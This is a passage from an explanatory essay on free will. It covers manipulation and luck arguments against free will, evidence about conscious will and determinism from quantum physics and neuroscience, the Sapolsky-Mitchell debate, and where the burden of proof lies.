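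Some compatibilists look for a relevant difference between the stories, but incompatibilists can often rewrite the stories to remove it. Others accept that the programmed Plum is responsible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, about a similar argument, that if the two people really are alike, it is just as reasonable to start with the ordinary person, who seems responsible, and conclude that the manipulated person is responsible too. People may be reluctant to blame Plum largely because of the sinister neuroscientists, who are irrelevant if Pereboom is right.

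Pereboom's argument against most forms of libertarianism is a version of the luck objection. Van Inwagen illustrated the objection by imagining that God rolls history back to a moment before an undetermined choice and lets it run again. Nothing about Ruth settles which choice she makes, even if she is now awake at the fridge and consciously torn about the milk. The same problem arose when her Sunday night was rewound. If her selfishness raised the probability of taking the milk to 0.9, she would still leave it in about 100 out of 1,000 replays, and nothing about her would explain why she left it in those replays. Pereboom calls this the disappearing agent objection because the agent does nothing further to settle the choice at the point where it could go either way.

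The libertarian Robert Kane replies that causes don't have to guarantee their effects. If Ruth takes the milk, her desire for it causes her to take it, and if she leaves it, her concern for her flatmate causes her to leave it. Either way, she acts for a reason of her own, which is a good answer to the charge that an undetermined choice must be completely random. But Kane's reply doesn't explain why she takes the milk *rather than* leaving it, and sceptics think she needs control over exactly that. Balaguer would say that she has this control because nothing apart from her own conscious choosing settles the matter, but sceptics would say that "her choosing" is only a name for the undetermined event.

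Other libertarians say that Ruth herself causes her decision, and that no event, not even her having a reason, causes her to do so. Pereboom thinks this could in theory give her enough control but can't be reconciled with the best physical theories.

Levy thinks that responsibility requires consciousness, but that luck rules out responsibility even for people who meet this requirement. Ruth was lucky or unlucky in the character she started with. If she later improved it, she did so either because of that original character or through further luck, such as what happened to occur to her at the time. As Levy puts it, "we cannot undo the effects of luck with more luck". Compatibilists can reply, much as they do to Strawson, that she doesn't need to have escaped luck altogether to be responsible.

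Whether or not these arguments succeed, Strawson, Pereboom and Levy all describe ways people could lack free will even if determinism is false.

### The premise about consciousness

Denying conscious will can also lead someone to deny free will without assuming determinism. But this step needs the added premise that people act freely only if their conscious intentions cause what they do. Wegner's evidence doesn't bear on that premise, and Velmans would reject it.

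A stronger version of the premise is that an action is free only if nothing unconscious started the process that led to it. Libet's results look much more threatening on this assumption. But Pereboom and Caruso point out that almost everyone who believes in free will thinks the causes of a free action go back to events the agent wasn't conscious of. They also endorse Levy's objection that this sort of control would require people to control the system that controls their actions, then whatever controls that system, and so on. If freedom requires this, it is impossible for purely conceptual reasons, regardless of what measurements of readiness potentials show.

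The weaker premise needs evidence that conscious intentions never cause actions, which neither Wegner nor Libet provided. The stronger premise makes their evidence unnecessary, but it requires something like the infinite series in Strawson's argument.

### Caruso's two grounds for scepticism

In his 2012 book *Free will and consciousness*, Caruso combined determinism with the claim that conscious will is an illusion. He called his view "hard-enough determinism". It allows for some indeterminism in the universe, but he thought that quantum events "cancel out before reaching the required neural level", so human decisions are determined or very nearly so. In the first three chapters, he discussed the traditional debate and rejected both libertarianism and compatibilism, partly using the consequence argument. The other four chapters are about consciousness.

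In those chapters, Caruso used Libet's and Wegner's work to argue that the feeling of conscious will is an illusion, though he thought that unconscious mental states do cause actions. He also tried to explain why people feel free. On the theory of consciousness he favoured, a mental state is conscious when the person has a further thought about being in that state. Ruth can therefore be conscious of her intention to make tea without being conscious of what caused it. Because she doesn't notice a cause, she concludes that her intention was uncaused.

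Like Spinoza's explanation, this one doesn't imply determinism. The arguments in the first three chapters don't require her intention to be ineffective. Caruso's later work shows that the two parts are separate. In his chapter with Pereboom, he rejected the argument from neuroscience but remained a sceptic. *Free Will Skepticism* (Caruso 2021) defends scepticism on the basis of hard incompatibilism and luck.

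Reviewers found problems in both parts of the 2012 book. Torres and Fajardo-Chica (2013), in *Gregg D. Caruso*, think that Caruso's distinction between hard determinism and hard-enough determinism is useless because he denies that indeterminism could make people free. They are right that the distinction doesn't affect his conclusion about free will, but it does reduce what he has to prove about physics. He needs to show only that chance makes almost no difference to people's decisions, not that the universe contains no chance.

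The same reviewers say research on hidden influences supports "another kind of determinism", in which unconscious processes and unnoticed features of the environment guide behaviour. But these influences can guide behaviour without determining it.

Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Free Will and Consciousness* objects that Caruso seems to think a decision can't be free unless all its causes are available to consciousness. People are complicated, so it is unreasonable to expect them to be aware of everything that contributes to a decision. This objection is convincing and resembles the one Caruso later endorsed against Libet.

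### Who denies what

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Wegner as a hard determinist, while Information Philosopher groups him with Pereboom as someone who thinks free will is an illusion. Neither classification is quite right, because Wegner didn't think free will and determinism were in competition, and Pereboom rejects the argument people usually take from Wegner's work. Comparing their positions on each of the three claims separately is more informative.

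| | Conscious will does not cause action | Nobody has free will | Determinism is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wegner | Sometimes wrote as if it were true, but disowned the strong version | Regarded free will as a feeling, which people do have | Assumed it |
| Caruso in 2012 | Agreed with Wegner about the illusion, but thought unconscious mental states cause actions | Accepted it | Accepted it for human decisions, or very nearly |
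| Pereboom | Rejects the arguments for it | Accepts it | Takes no side |
| Strawson | Doesn't need it for his argument | Accepts it, if free will requires ultimate responsibility | Takes no side |
| Velmans | Accepts that the experience of deciding doesn't make the choice | Rejects it | Assumes it |
| A standard compatibilist | Usually rejects it | Rejects it | Doesn't need to take a side |

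## The evidence for determinism

Wegner and Velmans assumed determinism, and Caruso accepted it in 2012 for human decisions. Determinism doesn't follow from anything they showed about conscious will, so it needs separate evidence. The amount needed depends on the claim. Ruling out libertarian free will requires much less than determinism about the whole universe, and Balaguer sets out a scale of theses that would be enough.

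| Thesis | What has only one possible outcome |
|---|---|
| Universal determinism | Every event, including what each electron does |
| Macro-level determinism | Every large-scale event, whatever electrons do |
| Neural determinism | Every event in the brain's nerve cells |
| Torn-decision determinism | Every choice between options that seem tied for best |

The last three also have "virtual" versions, in which one outcome is overwhelmingly likely rather than certain. These would also rule out libertarian free will, since a one-in-a-million chance that Ruth chooses coffee wouldn't leave her choice open in the way a libertarian needs. Balaguer argues that nobody has good evidence for any of these theses, though he doesn't think anyone has good evidence against them either.

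### Quantum theory

Universal determinism is true only if it holds for the smallest events. Quantum mechanics, the theory of those events, often gives only probabilities. Suppose a physicist prepares a thousand electrons with their spin, a sort of built-in rotation, all pointing in the same direction. She then measures their spin along a direction at right angles to the first. About half come out "up" and half "down", and quantum mechanics gives her no way to predict the result for any particular electron.

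Some undiscovered fact about each electron, a hidden variable, may settle its result, or nothing may. Interpretations of quantum mechanics are theories of what really happens in such measurements, and they disagree about determinism. In July 2025, *Nature* published a survey in which physicists and other researchers chose their favourite interpretation. The shares below come from Scientific American's reprint of the article, *Physicists Can’t Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality*.

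| Interpretation | What happens to the electron | Determinism | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen | It has no definite spin in the new direction until someone measures it | Usually read as false | 36% |
| Epistemic | The theory describes only what people know about it | Left open | 17% |
| Many worlds | Both results happen, in different branches of the universe | True of all the branches taken together | 15% |
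| Bohmian mechanics | A wave guides it, and its exact starting position settles the result | True | 7% |
| Spontaneous collapse | Its wave settles on one result at random | False | 4% |

Twenty-two per cent of respondents chose one of the two deterministic interpretations. This doesn't show that determinism is a minority view among physicists, because the survey asked about interpretations, not determinism directly, and 63 per cent of those who chose Copenhagen regard the wave function as mere information. Only 24 per cent of respondents thought their favourite interpretation was correct, and the rest considered it adequate or useful. *Nature* emailed more than 15,000 researchers and received about 1,100 replies, so the respondents may not be typical.

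Experiments haven't settled the matter because the interpretations make broadly the same predictions. In the 1960s, the physicist John Bell ruled out theories on which particles have definite properties before anyone measures them and only their immediate surroundings can influence them. People sometimes say this refuted determinism, but Bohmian mechanics, which is deterministic, survives because it allows influences from far away. Balaguer points out that Bell himself favoured it. Future experiments may help decide between the interpretations. Some physicists argued in 2025 that the speed at which particles pass through barriers doesn't fit Bohmian mechanics.

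*Luck Swallows Everything*, an essay on free will, concludes that physics gives us no more reason to reject determinism than to accept it. This conclusion is fair, and it counts equally against the claim that quantum mechanics has refuted determinism.

### Honderich's spoon

The British philosopher Ted Honderich thought that everyday life provides better evidence. In a passage that Balaguer quotes, he observed that no spoon has ever mysteriously levitated at breakfast. He thought that, apart from the choices in dispute, our lives consist of "nothing but events that we take to have fundamental explanations". So by induction we should expect every event, including choices, to have one.

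This supports determinism only if a fundamental explanation is something that guaranteed the event. Balaguer replies that we constantly come across events that nobody has explained in this way. For example, Jack and Jill are both exposed to chicken pox, and only Jack falls ill, or a car runs out of petrol after 314 miles instead of 314.0001. Balaguer accepts that hidden factors may have guaranteed both outcomes. But Honderich's induction needs cases in which we know that something guaranteed the outcome, and we don't know that here.

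The spoon also gives little support to determinism, because indeterminists don't expect spoons to levitate. If the laws of nature make levitation so improbable that nobody will ever see it, spoons will appear to behave just as they would in a deterministic world. At most, the spoon is evidence that some large objects are virtually determined in some respects. That leaves open whether Ruth's brain is more like the spoon or Jack's chicken pox.

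In his abstract for *After compatibilism and incompatibilism*, Honderich calls determinism about decisions "a reasonable assumption", which is easier to accept than his claim elsewhere that experience has established it.

### Noise in nerve cells

Honderich also argued for neural determinism directly. He held that every type of mental event goes with a type of neural event, and that neural events have ordinary bodily causes. Balaguer accepts both claims but denies that determinism follows. Ruth's decision could be an event in her brain with ordinary causes that still left some chance that she would have coffee.

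To support determinism, Honderich claimed that neuroscientists everywhere take a cause to necessitate its effect. Their textbooks don't support this claim. According to one that Balaguer quotes, when an electrical pulse reaches the end of a nerve cell, the cell doesn't always release transmitter, the chemical that carries the signal to the next cell, and sometimes it releases transmitter without any pulse. The same stimulus also produces a different sequence of pulses each time, so researchers usually describe a cell by its average rate of firing. Some of this variation comes from ion channels, tiny gates in the cell's membrane that let charged particles through.

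The probabilities in textbooks may only reflect what scientists don't know, so none of this refutes neural determinism. When Balaguer asked several neuroscientists about it, Sebastian Seung said that whether these processes are truly random is more a question for physics than for neuroscience. Christof Koch said that nobody yet knew how much of the randomness came from quantum events that the cell's chemistry magnifies and how much from the ordinary jostling of molecules. The jostling could be deterministic even if nobody could ever predict it.

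### Tegmark's calculation

One argument from physics seems to rule out the first of Koch's possibilities. Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, set out to test the idea, due mainly to the physicist Roger Penrose, that the brain is a quantum computer. Such a computer relies on superpositions, states in which a particle is in some sense in two conditions at once. Contact with the surroundings destroys superpositions, a process called decoherence. Tegmark estimated how long one could last in a nerve cell, roughly as follows:

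1. When a nerve cell fires, about a million sodium ions pass through its membrane.
2. If the cell were in a superposition of firing and not firing, each of those ions would be both inside and outside, about 10 nanometres apart.
3. A single collision with a water molecule or another ion is enough to destroy an ion's superposition over that distance, and an ion has such a collision about every 10⁻¹⁴ seconds.
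4. One collision by any of the million ions destroys the whole superposition, so it lasts about 10⁻¹⁴ ÷ 10⁶ = 10⁻²⁰ seconds.

A nerve cell takes between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³ seconds to fire, which is far longer than the superposition lasts. The 10⁻¹³ seconds that philosophers often quote for the superposition is Tegmark's figure for microtubules, the tiny tubes inside cells where Penrose thought the quantum computing took place. Defenders of Penrose's theory recalculated this figure and got 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds, but Balaguer suspects most experts would side with Tegmark.

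Tegmark's calculation doesn't show that quantum chance can't affect decisions, although some writers have concluded that it does. Decoherence ends a superposition without explaining why one result appears and not the other. An ion channel might be in a superposition of open and closed for a very short time and then, by chance, turn out to be open. If the cell was close to firing, that might be enough to make it fire. Balaguer describes a model of this kind, in which some neural events depend on undetermined events among their smallest parts, and he points out that it doesn't require large superpositions. Tegmark himself wrote that a simulation might need a random number generator to imitate the brain correctly.

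### Whether chance cancels out

Chance events at the quantum level may be too small and too numerous to matter. Honderich called this view near-determinism. Caruso quotes him in *Origination, Moral Responsibility, and Life-Hopes* as saying that there may be chance among particles, but "it's all cause and effect in what you might call real life". The Stanford biologist Robert Sapolsky argues similarly in *Determined* (2023) that quantum chance washes out before it can affect anything as large as a brain.

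Balaguer (2025), in *Sapolsky-Freedom and Libertarian-Freedom*, replies that quantum chance can't always cancel out at large scales. If an electron's spin is undetermined, so is the reading on the large instrument that measures it. This refutes the claim that chance never reaches the large scale. But physicists build their instruments to magnify the effects of single particles, and it is uncertain whether nerve cells do anything similar.

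A simple model shows when chance would cancel out. Suppose that 10,000 cells in Ruth's brain vote for tea or coffee, each independently of the others, and the majority wins. If each cell has a 51 per cent chance of voting for tea, tea wins about 98 times out of 100. With a million cells, coffee would almost never win. But if each cell's chance is exactly 50 per cent, tea and coffee are equally likely to win however many cells there are.

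So averaging can turn a slight leaning into near-certainty, though it can't break an exact tie. This is a problem for libertarians, because Ruth could feel completely torn while her brain had a leaning too small for her to notice. But the model exaggerates the problem by treating the cells as independent. Real nerve cells excite and inhibit one another, so many of them may vary together, and averaging doesn't remove the variation they share.

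*Reframing the Free Will Debate* (2025) defends a more realistic picture, in which noise is everywhere in the brain and networks of cells are often poised between stability and change, so that their overall activity could develop in more than one way. It rejects the idea that a single quantum event works its way up through the brain and produces a decision, since neural systems are largely insensitive to exactly when each cell fires. If this picture is right and the noise is truly undetermined, even virtual neural determinism is false. But whether the noise is undetermined depends on the unsettled questions about physics.

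### Evidence about torn decisions

The narrowest way to argue against libertarians is to show that something unconscious settles torn decisions, whatever the rest of the brain does. Libet's finding that the readiness potential begins before people are aware of wanting to move looks like evidence for this. Balaguer is willing to suppose that unconscious activity starts the process. He then describes two models on which it still doesn't affect which option a person chooses. Applied to Ruth, they look like this:

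- **Model A:** The readiness potential is part of what makes her decide at that moment, and has nothing to do with whether she picks tea or coffee.
- **Model B:** The readiness potential is part of the process by which her reasons lead to a decision. It ensures that she will choose between tea and coffee and not, say, orange juice, but it doesn't settle which of the two she picks.

Balaguer admits that there is no good evidence for either model, but argues that the readiness potential is not evidence against them. This seems right, especially since Libet's students had only one movement to make.

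The brain scans by Soon's team are harder to accommodate, because they gave some indication of which button a person would press. If the early activity shifts the odds from 50:50 to 60:40, the choice isn't wholly undetermined, and neither model applies. A libertarian can answer that these were arbitrary choices, not torn decisions, in which a person has different reasons for each option. Balaguer himself draws this distinction, and compares arbitrary choices to the one facing Buridan's ass, the donkey in a fable that starves between two identical piles of hay. The distinction is sound, but it means Soon's experiment didn't test torn decisions, so it isn't evidence that they're undetermined either.

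Psychologists have also found many unconscious influences on behaviour. In a 1992 experiment, people heard a click and raised either their left or their right finger. Magnetic stimulation of one side of the brain affected which finger they chose, without their knowing it. Balaguer replies that if a magnet can push people towards an option, it doesn't follow that something is always pushing them. Much of the other research concerns actions people take without first making a decision, such as jerking the steering wheel to avoid a child. Libertarians can also accept that hidden influences settle many torn decisions, as long as they don't settle all of them.

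That last reply is logically sound, but it makes libertarianism very hard to test. To refute the view, researchers would have to find a hidden influence behind practically every torn decision, and to confirm it they would have to show that the complete state of the world left somebody's options evenly balanced, but nobody knows how to do either.

### Sapolsky's cumulative case

Sapolsky thinks this search for one decisive experiment is a mistake. According to a review of *Determined* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, his conclusion isn't new, but his book adds a mass of specific evidence from many sciences. He argues that each science explains part of what a person does, and that together they leave no room for anything else.

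*In defense of our lives as biological machines* (Sapolsky, 2025) illustrates the case for determinism with a woman who asks for chocolate ice cream. The smell of chocolate half a minute earlier may have influenced her. A miserable day may have raised her stress hormones, which make people less willing to risk an unfamiliar flavour. Her childhood shaped the frontal cortex that is now failing to keep her on her diet. Her genes gave her the taste receptors she has, and whether her ancestors kept cattle affected whether her culture thinks of milk as food for adults. She chose none of these influences, and Sapolsky concludes that the sort of person she is in that moment is "entirely a function of what came before".

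He therefore argues that two options are never perfectly balanced, even if they feel that way, because too much is going on beneath the surface. He also points out that people once blamed schizophrenia on bad mothers and dyslexia on laziness, until scientists found biological explanations. He expects the same to happen with whatever behaviour still looks free.

This is a much better induction than Honderich's, because it draws on human behaviour rather than on objects such as spoons. The voting model strengthens it, since even a minute imbalance might be enough to make one option almost certain. But finding more and more influences on behaviour doesn't show that they jointly guarantee what people do. Showing that would require the unexplained part of behaviour to shrink towards nothing, and Sapolsky concedes that biology and environment don't explain everything now and, because of chaos,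 never will.

It isn't clear that he believes in determinism as philosophers define it. He says that the future was not already determined after the Big Bang, because complicated systems are chaotic, and that each moment "contains multiple possible futures". Determinism could still be true if he means that nobody could have predicted the future, but he is an indeterminist if he means that more than one future really was possible. He most consistently defends the claim that nobody chose the biology and circumstances that made them who they are. As Strawson and Levy argued, that would be a problem for free will whether or not determinism is true.

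### Mitchell's reply

Kevin Mitchell, a geneticist and neuroscientist at Trinity College Dublin, defends free will in his book *Free Agents* (2023). In *Undetermined* (2025), he replies to Sapolsky that everyone accepts that genes, hormones and childhood shape who people are. Sapolsky needs evidence that these things together leave only one possible action, and Mitchell says there isn't any.

Mitchell also finds Sapolsky's position odd. Sapolsky seems to accept that quantum events are undetermined and that the brain is noisy, but insists that a given situation always leads to the same action. Something would have to hold the action fixed despite the noise, presumably the person's beliefs and desires. Mitchell jokes that we would then have "so much control that we end up with no choice".

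Despite the joke, the position isn't absurd. A computer's electronic parts are slightly noisy, but it still adds correctly practically every time because engineers designed it to tolerate noise. Mitchell says thinking could be deterministic only if the underlying neural processes were completely deterministic. That may be true of strict determinism, but virtual determinism would support Sapolsky's argument just as well. Mitchell also treats noise in the brain as undetermined, but, as Koch pointed out, nobody has established that it is.

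Mitchell also argues that evolution and experience can't have fixed in advance how much weight a person will give to every consideration in every situation she might face, so she has to work it out at the time. He compares the brain to a court, where a judge has to weigh the circumstances because no set of laws and precedents could contain the right sentence for every possible case. Sapolsky replies that brains handle endless situations by sorting them into categories, as sea slugs and chimpanzees do, and that people don't choose how they came to have their categories.

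Neither argument bears much on determinism. A calculator can multiply two numbers that nobody has multiplied before. Nobody stored the answer in it, but the numbers and the way the calculator works determine the answer completely. So Ruth could face a new problem and really work it out in a deterministic world. Mitchell's argument is better as a defence of the idea that Ruth herself decides, which compatibilists would welcome.

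### Why chance in the brain isn't enough

If Mitchell is right about the noise, determinism is false, but people might still not be free. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) explains how an agent could use some randomness. It might choose each option with a probability proportional to how good it expects that option to be, instead of always taking the best one. If Ruth rated tea at 6 and coffee at 4, she would have tea 60 per cent of the time. But if her choices were entirely random, they would have no connection with her ratings, and she couldn't pursue any goal.

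A libertarian also has to explain why a quantum event in Ruth's brain would be something she did. Balaguer's answer is that the event must be part of her decision and not something that happens beforehand. If it is one of the many tiny events that make up the decision, then to say that it settled the matter is just to say that her decision did. He compares this to a baseball that breaks a window. The particles in the ball broke the window, and so did the ball, and these aren't rival explanations. (He admits that a decision has no sharp beginning, so in some cases there may be no fact about whether an event came before it or was part of it.)

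The comparison addresses the worry that particles leave nothing for Ruth to do, but not the worry about luck. In *Determinism and Its Relevance to the Free-Will Question*, Balaguer replies that if a torn decision is really Ruth's, she should choose tea in about fifty of a hundred replays and coffee in the rest. If she chose tea every time, we would suspect that something other than her conscious reasons explained her choices.

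That is a good reason to be suspicious if she picks tea in all hundred replays. But we should also expect fifty teas and fifty coffees if a random event in her brain picks her drink and she has no control over it, so we can't use the replays to tell whether she controls her choice. Balaguer accepts that some philosophers want a stronger kind of control than his account provides, in which the agent herself causes the choice, but he thinks his kind is still worth having.

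Even this kind would apply to only a few decisions a day. Balaguer thinks that when Ruth's reasons clearly favour one option, they determine or nearly determine what she does, and that this is good. If she sees her flatmate's name on the milk and has no doubt that she should leave it alone, a chance event that made her take it anyway would only stop her from acting on her reasons.

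## The burden of proof

The evidence neither establishes nor refutes determinism. When an argument reaches this point, people often say it was the other side's job to prove its case. Ballantyne, reviewing William Lycan's 2019 book *On Evidence in Philosophy*, quotes Lycan's cynical remark that if you can place the burden of proof on your opponent, "the game is 99 percent won".

A burden of proof is an obligation to supply evidence. If the person with the burden supplies none, everyone else should believe the opposite or suspend judgement. A contributor to Econlib's *knowledge reality and value book club part 3* complains that people who appeal to the burden of proof often don't make clear what they mean.

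The right response to an unsupported claim depends on whether evidence would have turned up if the claim were true. If Ruth's flatmate says there is an elephant in the kitchen and Ruth sees no sign of one, she should conclude that there is no elephant. If her flatmate says that the number of tea leaves in the caddy is even, Ruth has no evidence for that either, but she shouldn't conclude that the number is odd. Determinism is more like the claim about the tea leaves because, as far as anyone can tell at present, a deterministic world would look the same as a slightly indeterministic one. So if determinists can't support their view, it is sensible to suspend judgement rather than conclude that something is undetermined.

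### Assertions, defaults and harms

People place the burden of proof on someone for at least three different reasons, which they often confuse. Suppose the milk has disappeared and Ruth's flatmate says that Ruth drank it. The flatmate has to support the accusation simply because she made it.

Suppose Ruth replies that a burglar drank the milk. When milk disappears from a flat, somebody who lives there has usually drunk it. Ruth is departing from this default, so she needs to give a reason to think today was different. The strength of an appeal to a default depends on the reasons for treating it as the default.

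Now suppose the flatmate asks the landlord to evict Ruth over the milk. The flatmate needs much better evidence for this than for grumbling, because eviction would seriously harm Ruth. Here the burden concerns what to do as well as what to believe. The landlord might reasonably think Ruth probably drank the milk and still refuse to evict her.

### Whether determinists owe separate evidence

The argument for placing the burden on determinists relies on the fact that they are asserting something:

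1. Determinism is a positive claim about every event in the world.
2. Anyone who asserts such a claim owes evidence for it.
3. The evidence against conscious will doesn't establish determinism.
4. So anyone who asserts determinism owes separate evidence for it.

The word "positive" adds nothing to this argument. "Every event is determined" means the same as "no event is undetermined", and the burden of proof can't depend on which sentence someone uses.

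Determinism is a claim about every event, so it can't be more probable than the same claim about only some events. Evidence good enough to establish determinism about brains might therefore not be good enough to establish it about the universe. An indeterminist needs only one undetermined event, but to establish one she would also have to defend a sweeping claim, that nothing in the earlier state of the world, including any hidden variables, determined it.

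The principle that people owe evidence for what they assert is plausible, but it applies to everyone who takes a position. A libertarian who says that Ruth's choice of tea was undetermined therefore owes evidence too.

The premise about conscious will is the most secure, because the coin-flip world is possible and Wegner's results are about equally likely whether or not determinism is true. Nahmias thinks Wegner's evidence is inconclusive even about conscious will.

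So the argument works, though libertarians need evidence too. It leaves open whether determinists have separate evidence, which Sapolsky tries to provide in his survey of biology.

The burden of proof stays with determinists, although people often describe this result as "shifting" the burden to them. In court, a burden shifts when one side has done enough to require an answer. For example, if a prosecutor produces a recording of the defendant at the scene, the defendant then has to explain what he was doing there. Determinists, by contrast, needed evidence as soon as they asserted determinism, and Wegner's findings never provided it. The burden seems to shift only if one had mistaken his findings for a proof.

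The burden of proof could shift on a different claim, that conscious intentions cause actions. If psychologists varied people's conscious intentions in many kinds of action and found that this never changed what people did, anyone who still believed the claim would have to explain the results.

### Determinism as a working assumption

A determinist might answer that science has already made determinism the default. Scientists look for causes and keep finding them, and Wegner said psychologists assume that the mechanisms behind behaviour can be discovered.

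Looking for causes doesn't require determinism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that every event could have a cause even if determinism were false. Physicists routinely use probabilistic laws without first finding out whether something deterministic underlies them.

A working assumption is also different from a belief. Someone who has lost her keys may search the flat on the assumption that they are in it, because searching the whole city would be hopeless. This is a good policy, but it isn't evidence that the keys are there.

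The assumption does support a more limited demand. If a libertarian says that nothing further explains why Ruth chose tea, a psychologist can fairly ask how the libertarian knows this, and should keep looking in the meantime, because unexplained events have often turned out to have explanations. So scientific practice gives researchers a reason not to stop early, but this is much weaker than a reason to believe that they would always find an explanation.

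Some people who call themselves determinists defend a weaker claim than determinism. In *Another philosopher in Quillette goes after my determinism* (2019), the biologist Jerry Coyne describes his view as naturalism, which he takes to include both determinism and "stuff like quantum indeterminacy". His main point is that neither gives people any extra agency. This is easier to support than the claim that only one future is possible, but it is not determinism in the strict sense.

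### Lycan's default

Lycan uses the burden of proof for a different purpose. In *Free Will and the Burden of Proof* (2003), he sets out to attack several common beliefs, including the belief that free will and determinism at least appear to be incompatible, and that compatibilists therefore have to explain how they could coexist. The libertarian Laura Ekstrom, for example, wrote that a compatibilist "needs a positive argument". (Lycan used the same title for a chapter of his 2019 book.)

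Lycan thinks this is backwards. Nahmias, Morris and colleagues (2006), in *Is Incompatibilism Intuitive?*, explain his reasoning in terms of possible worlds. Let F mean that someone has free will and D that determinism is true. Then

- compatibilism says that F and D are both true in at least one possible world;
- incompatibilism says that F and D are not both true in any possible world.

A compatibilist needs only one possible world where free will and determinism coexist, while an incompatibilist has to show that there is none. Lycan holds that anyone who calls something impossible must argue for it, unless the impossibility is obvious. In *Resisting the Epistemic Argument for Compatibilism*, Todd and Rabern illustrate this presumption with the facts that there is water on Earth and that there is water on Mars. If someone asked you to show that these are compatible, you would probably ask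 why they shouldn't be.

This burden is separate from the determinist's, because incompatibilism doesn't imply that determinism is true. But someone who argues from determinism that nobody has free will has both burdens. She must provide evidence that the world is deterministic and an argument that determinism would rule out free will.

The blog post *Prima-facie incompatibilities* (2006) reports that Lycan said more bluntly in class that, at first sight, anything is compatible with anything. Its author, who heard him, objects that philosophers and mathematicians can often tell that a claim is true before they have found a proof, and that such guesses are better than chance. The author adds that, under Lycan's own theory of knowledge, people should begin by believing whatever seems plausible to them. If incompatibilism seems plausible to Ruth, then under that theory she has some justification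 for believing it before hearing any argument.

This is a fair objection to the idea that incompatibilists begin with nothing. But the presumption matters less than Lycan implies with his joke about the 99 per cent, because incompatibilists have supplied the consequence argument. Anyone who rejects it has to say which step is wrong, not just that compatibilism is the default.

Lycan's broader method offers a way to respond to an argument without finding the mistake in it. He follows the philosopher G. E. Moore, who answered sceptics by comparing how plausible different claims are. If a clever argument implies that you don't know you have hands, it is more reasonable to doubt one of its abstract premises than to doubt that you have hands. Similarly, Ruth might be surer that she sometimes acts freely than that rule Beta is valid. Ballantyne wonders whether this method fits with another of Lycan's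 principles, that people don't know a claim if equally intelligent and well-informed people deny it and have reasons for denying it, since many such people deny that Moore's method works.

A bigger problem here is that the method doesn't favour compatibilism in particular. Someone who is sure that she acts freely can keep both that belief and rule Beta by rejecting determinism. David Lewis tried to close this gap with an argument that Todd and Rabern reconstruct. It goes roughly like this:

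1. People know that they sometimes act freely.
2. Nobody knows that determinism is false.
3. So, as far as anyone can tell, people act freely *and* determinism is true.
4. If two things could both be true as far as anyone can tell, then it is possible for both to be true.
5. So free will is compatible with determinism.

Step 4 isn't always true. For all Ruth knows at breakfast, 1,001 is prime, but it is 7 times 143 and couldn't have been prime. Likewise, for all anyone once knew, water contained no hydrogen. Lewis thought such exceptions belong to a few special classes. Some concern mathematics or what is possible, and others concern things like water, whose nature people had to discover by experiment. He didn't think the question about freedom belonged to any of them.

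Todd and Rabern resist the argument by defending van Inwagen's unusual position. Van Inwagen believes that people are free and that determinism would rule out freedom. But he says that if science proved determinism, he would keep his belief in freedom and give up incompatibilism. Critics call this flip-flopping. Todd and Rabern think it is principled, and it seems reasonable to give up the belief one holds less firmly when new evidence shows that two beliefs can't both be true.

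It leaves van Inwagen with a burden, though. If he knows that people are free and that freedom rules out determinism, he can deduce that determinism is false without doing any physics. That is surprising, and Todd and Rabern accept that libertarians have to say something about it.

### Experience and ordinary judgement

Lewis's argument and Moore's method both start from the claim that people know they are free. The obvious support for this claim is experience. It seems to Ruth that she decides things and that her decisions move her, and she might say that anyone who wants to persuade her otherwise should provide evidence. *Free Will and External Reality* takes this approach to libertarian free will, comparing doubts about it with doubts about the existence of an external world.

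Wegner's work weakens this default, but more for some claims than for others. The feeling of willing an action is indirect and fallible but still decent evidence, so the default assumption that Ruth's intentions help cause her actions still holds, though with less support than she might have thought.

The default that her choices are undetermined is much harder to justify. To experience her choice as undetermined, Ruth would have to detect that nothing had settled it, not even brain processes she can't observe. Wegner didn't test this, but if people can be wrong about whether they stopped a cursor, it is hard to see how they could feel the absence of every hidden cause.

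When a critic complained that his theory conflicted with common sense, Wegner replied that common sense would also have told Copernicus to keep quiet. But he didn't think his own presumption should settle the matter either. He wrote that whether conscious thoughts cause actions was "an empirical question".

Philosophers also appeal to what ordinary people think about determinism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that determinism isn't part of common sense, so nobody can appeal to common sense to make it the default. Philosophers disagree about whether ordinary people are incompatibilists. The libertarian Robert Kane says that most begin as incompatibilists and "have to be talked out of" it by clever philosophers. If he is right, compatibilists depart from the default.

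Nahmias and colleagues argue that incompatibilists need this support more than compatibilists do, because their account of free will requires more of the world. They compare two imaginary philosophers. Hal thinks that an action is an event that a person's beliefs and desires cause in the right way. Dave agrees, but adds that the beliefs and desires can't be physical. Dave might be right, but he needs a reason for the extra condition. Incompatibilists similarly add the condition that free actions can't be determined. If ordinary people don't already accept that condition, it is unclear why anyone should want to make the concept more demanding. If ordinary people turn out to be incompatibilists, compatibilists have an easier fallback, because they can recommend a slightly less demanding concept.

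Experiments haven't settled whether ordinary people think free will is compatible with determinism. In the studies by Nahmias and colleagues, people read about a supercomputer that could infallibly predict every action, and a strong majority said that a bank robber in that world acted of his own free will and deserved blame. But the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that the answers in Nichols and Knobe's experiment depended on the question. 86 per cent said that no one in a deterministic universe could be fully responsible, but when asked about a particular man who had burned his family to death, 72 per cent held him responsible.

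Some people contradict themselves. In a discussion under *Do People Think That Free Will Is Incompatible with Determinism?*, Sam Murray (not Dylan Murray, who worked on the bypassing studies) describes participants who agreed that a person in a deterministic world would do something no matter what, but also that there was at least a slight chance he could have chosen not to, even with the same past and laws. Murray thinks that people who haven't taken a philosophy class may have no concept of determinism. Knobe thinks that they have both intuitions, as many philosophers do, but aren't bothered by the conflict.

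On either explanation, ordinary judgement doesn't provide a stable default about whether free will is compatible with determinism. It is still relevant, because philosophers who ignored ordinary praise and blame could end up discussing something other than free will. But how people use the concept can't show whether the world is deterministic, any more than their ideas about falling objects can settle questions in physics.

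### Neutrality

If no default is secure, it may be best to take no position. Balaguer calls determinism about torn decisions "an open empirical question" and thinks people should remain neutral until there is better evidence. He allows that determinists may have points worth considering, but he thinks their arguments don't give people reason to believe the conclusion once they have considered everything.

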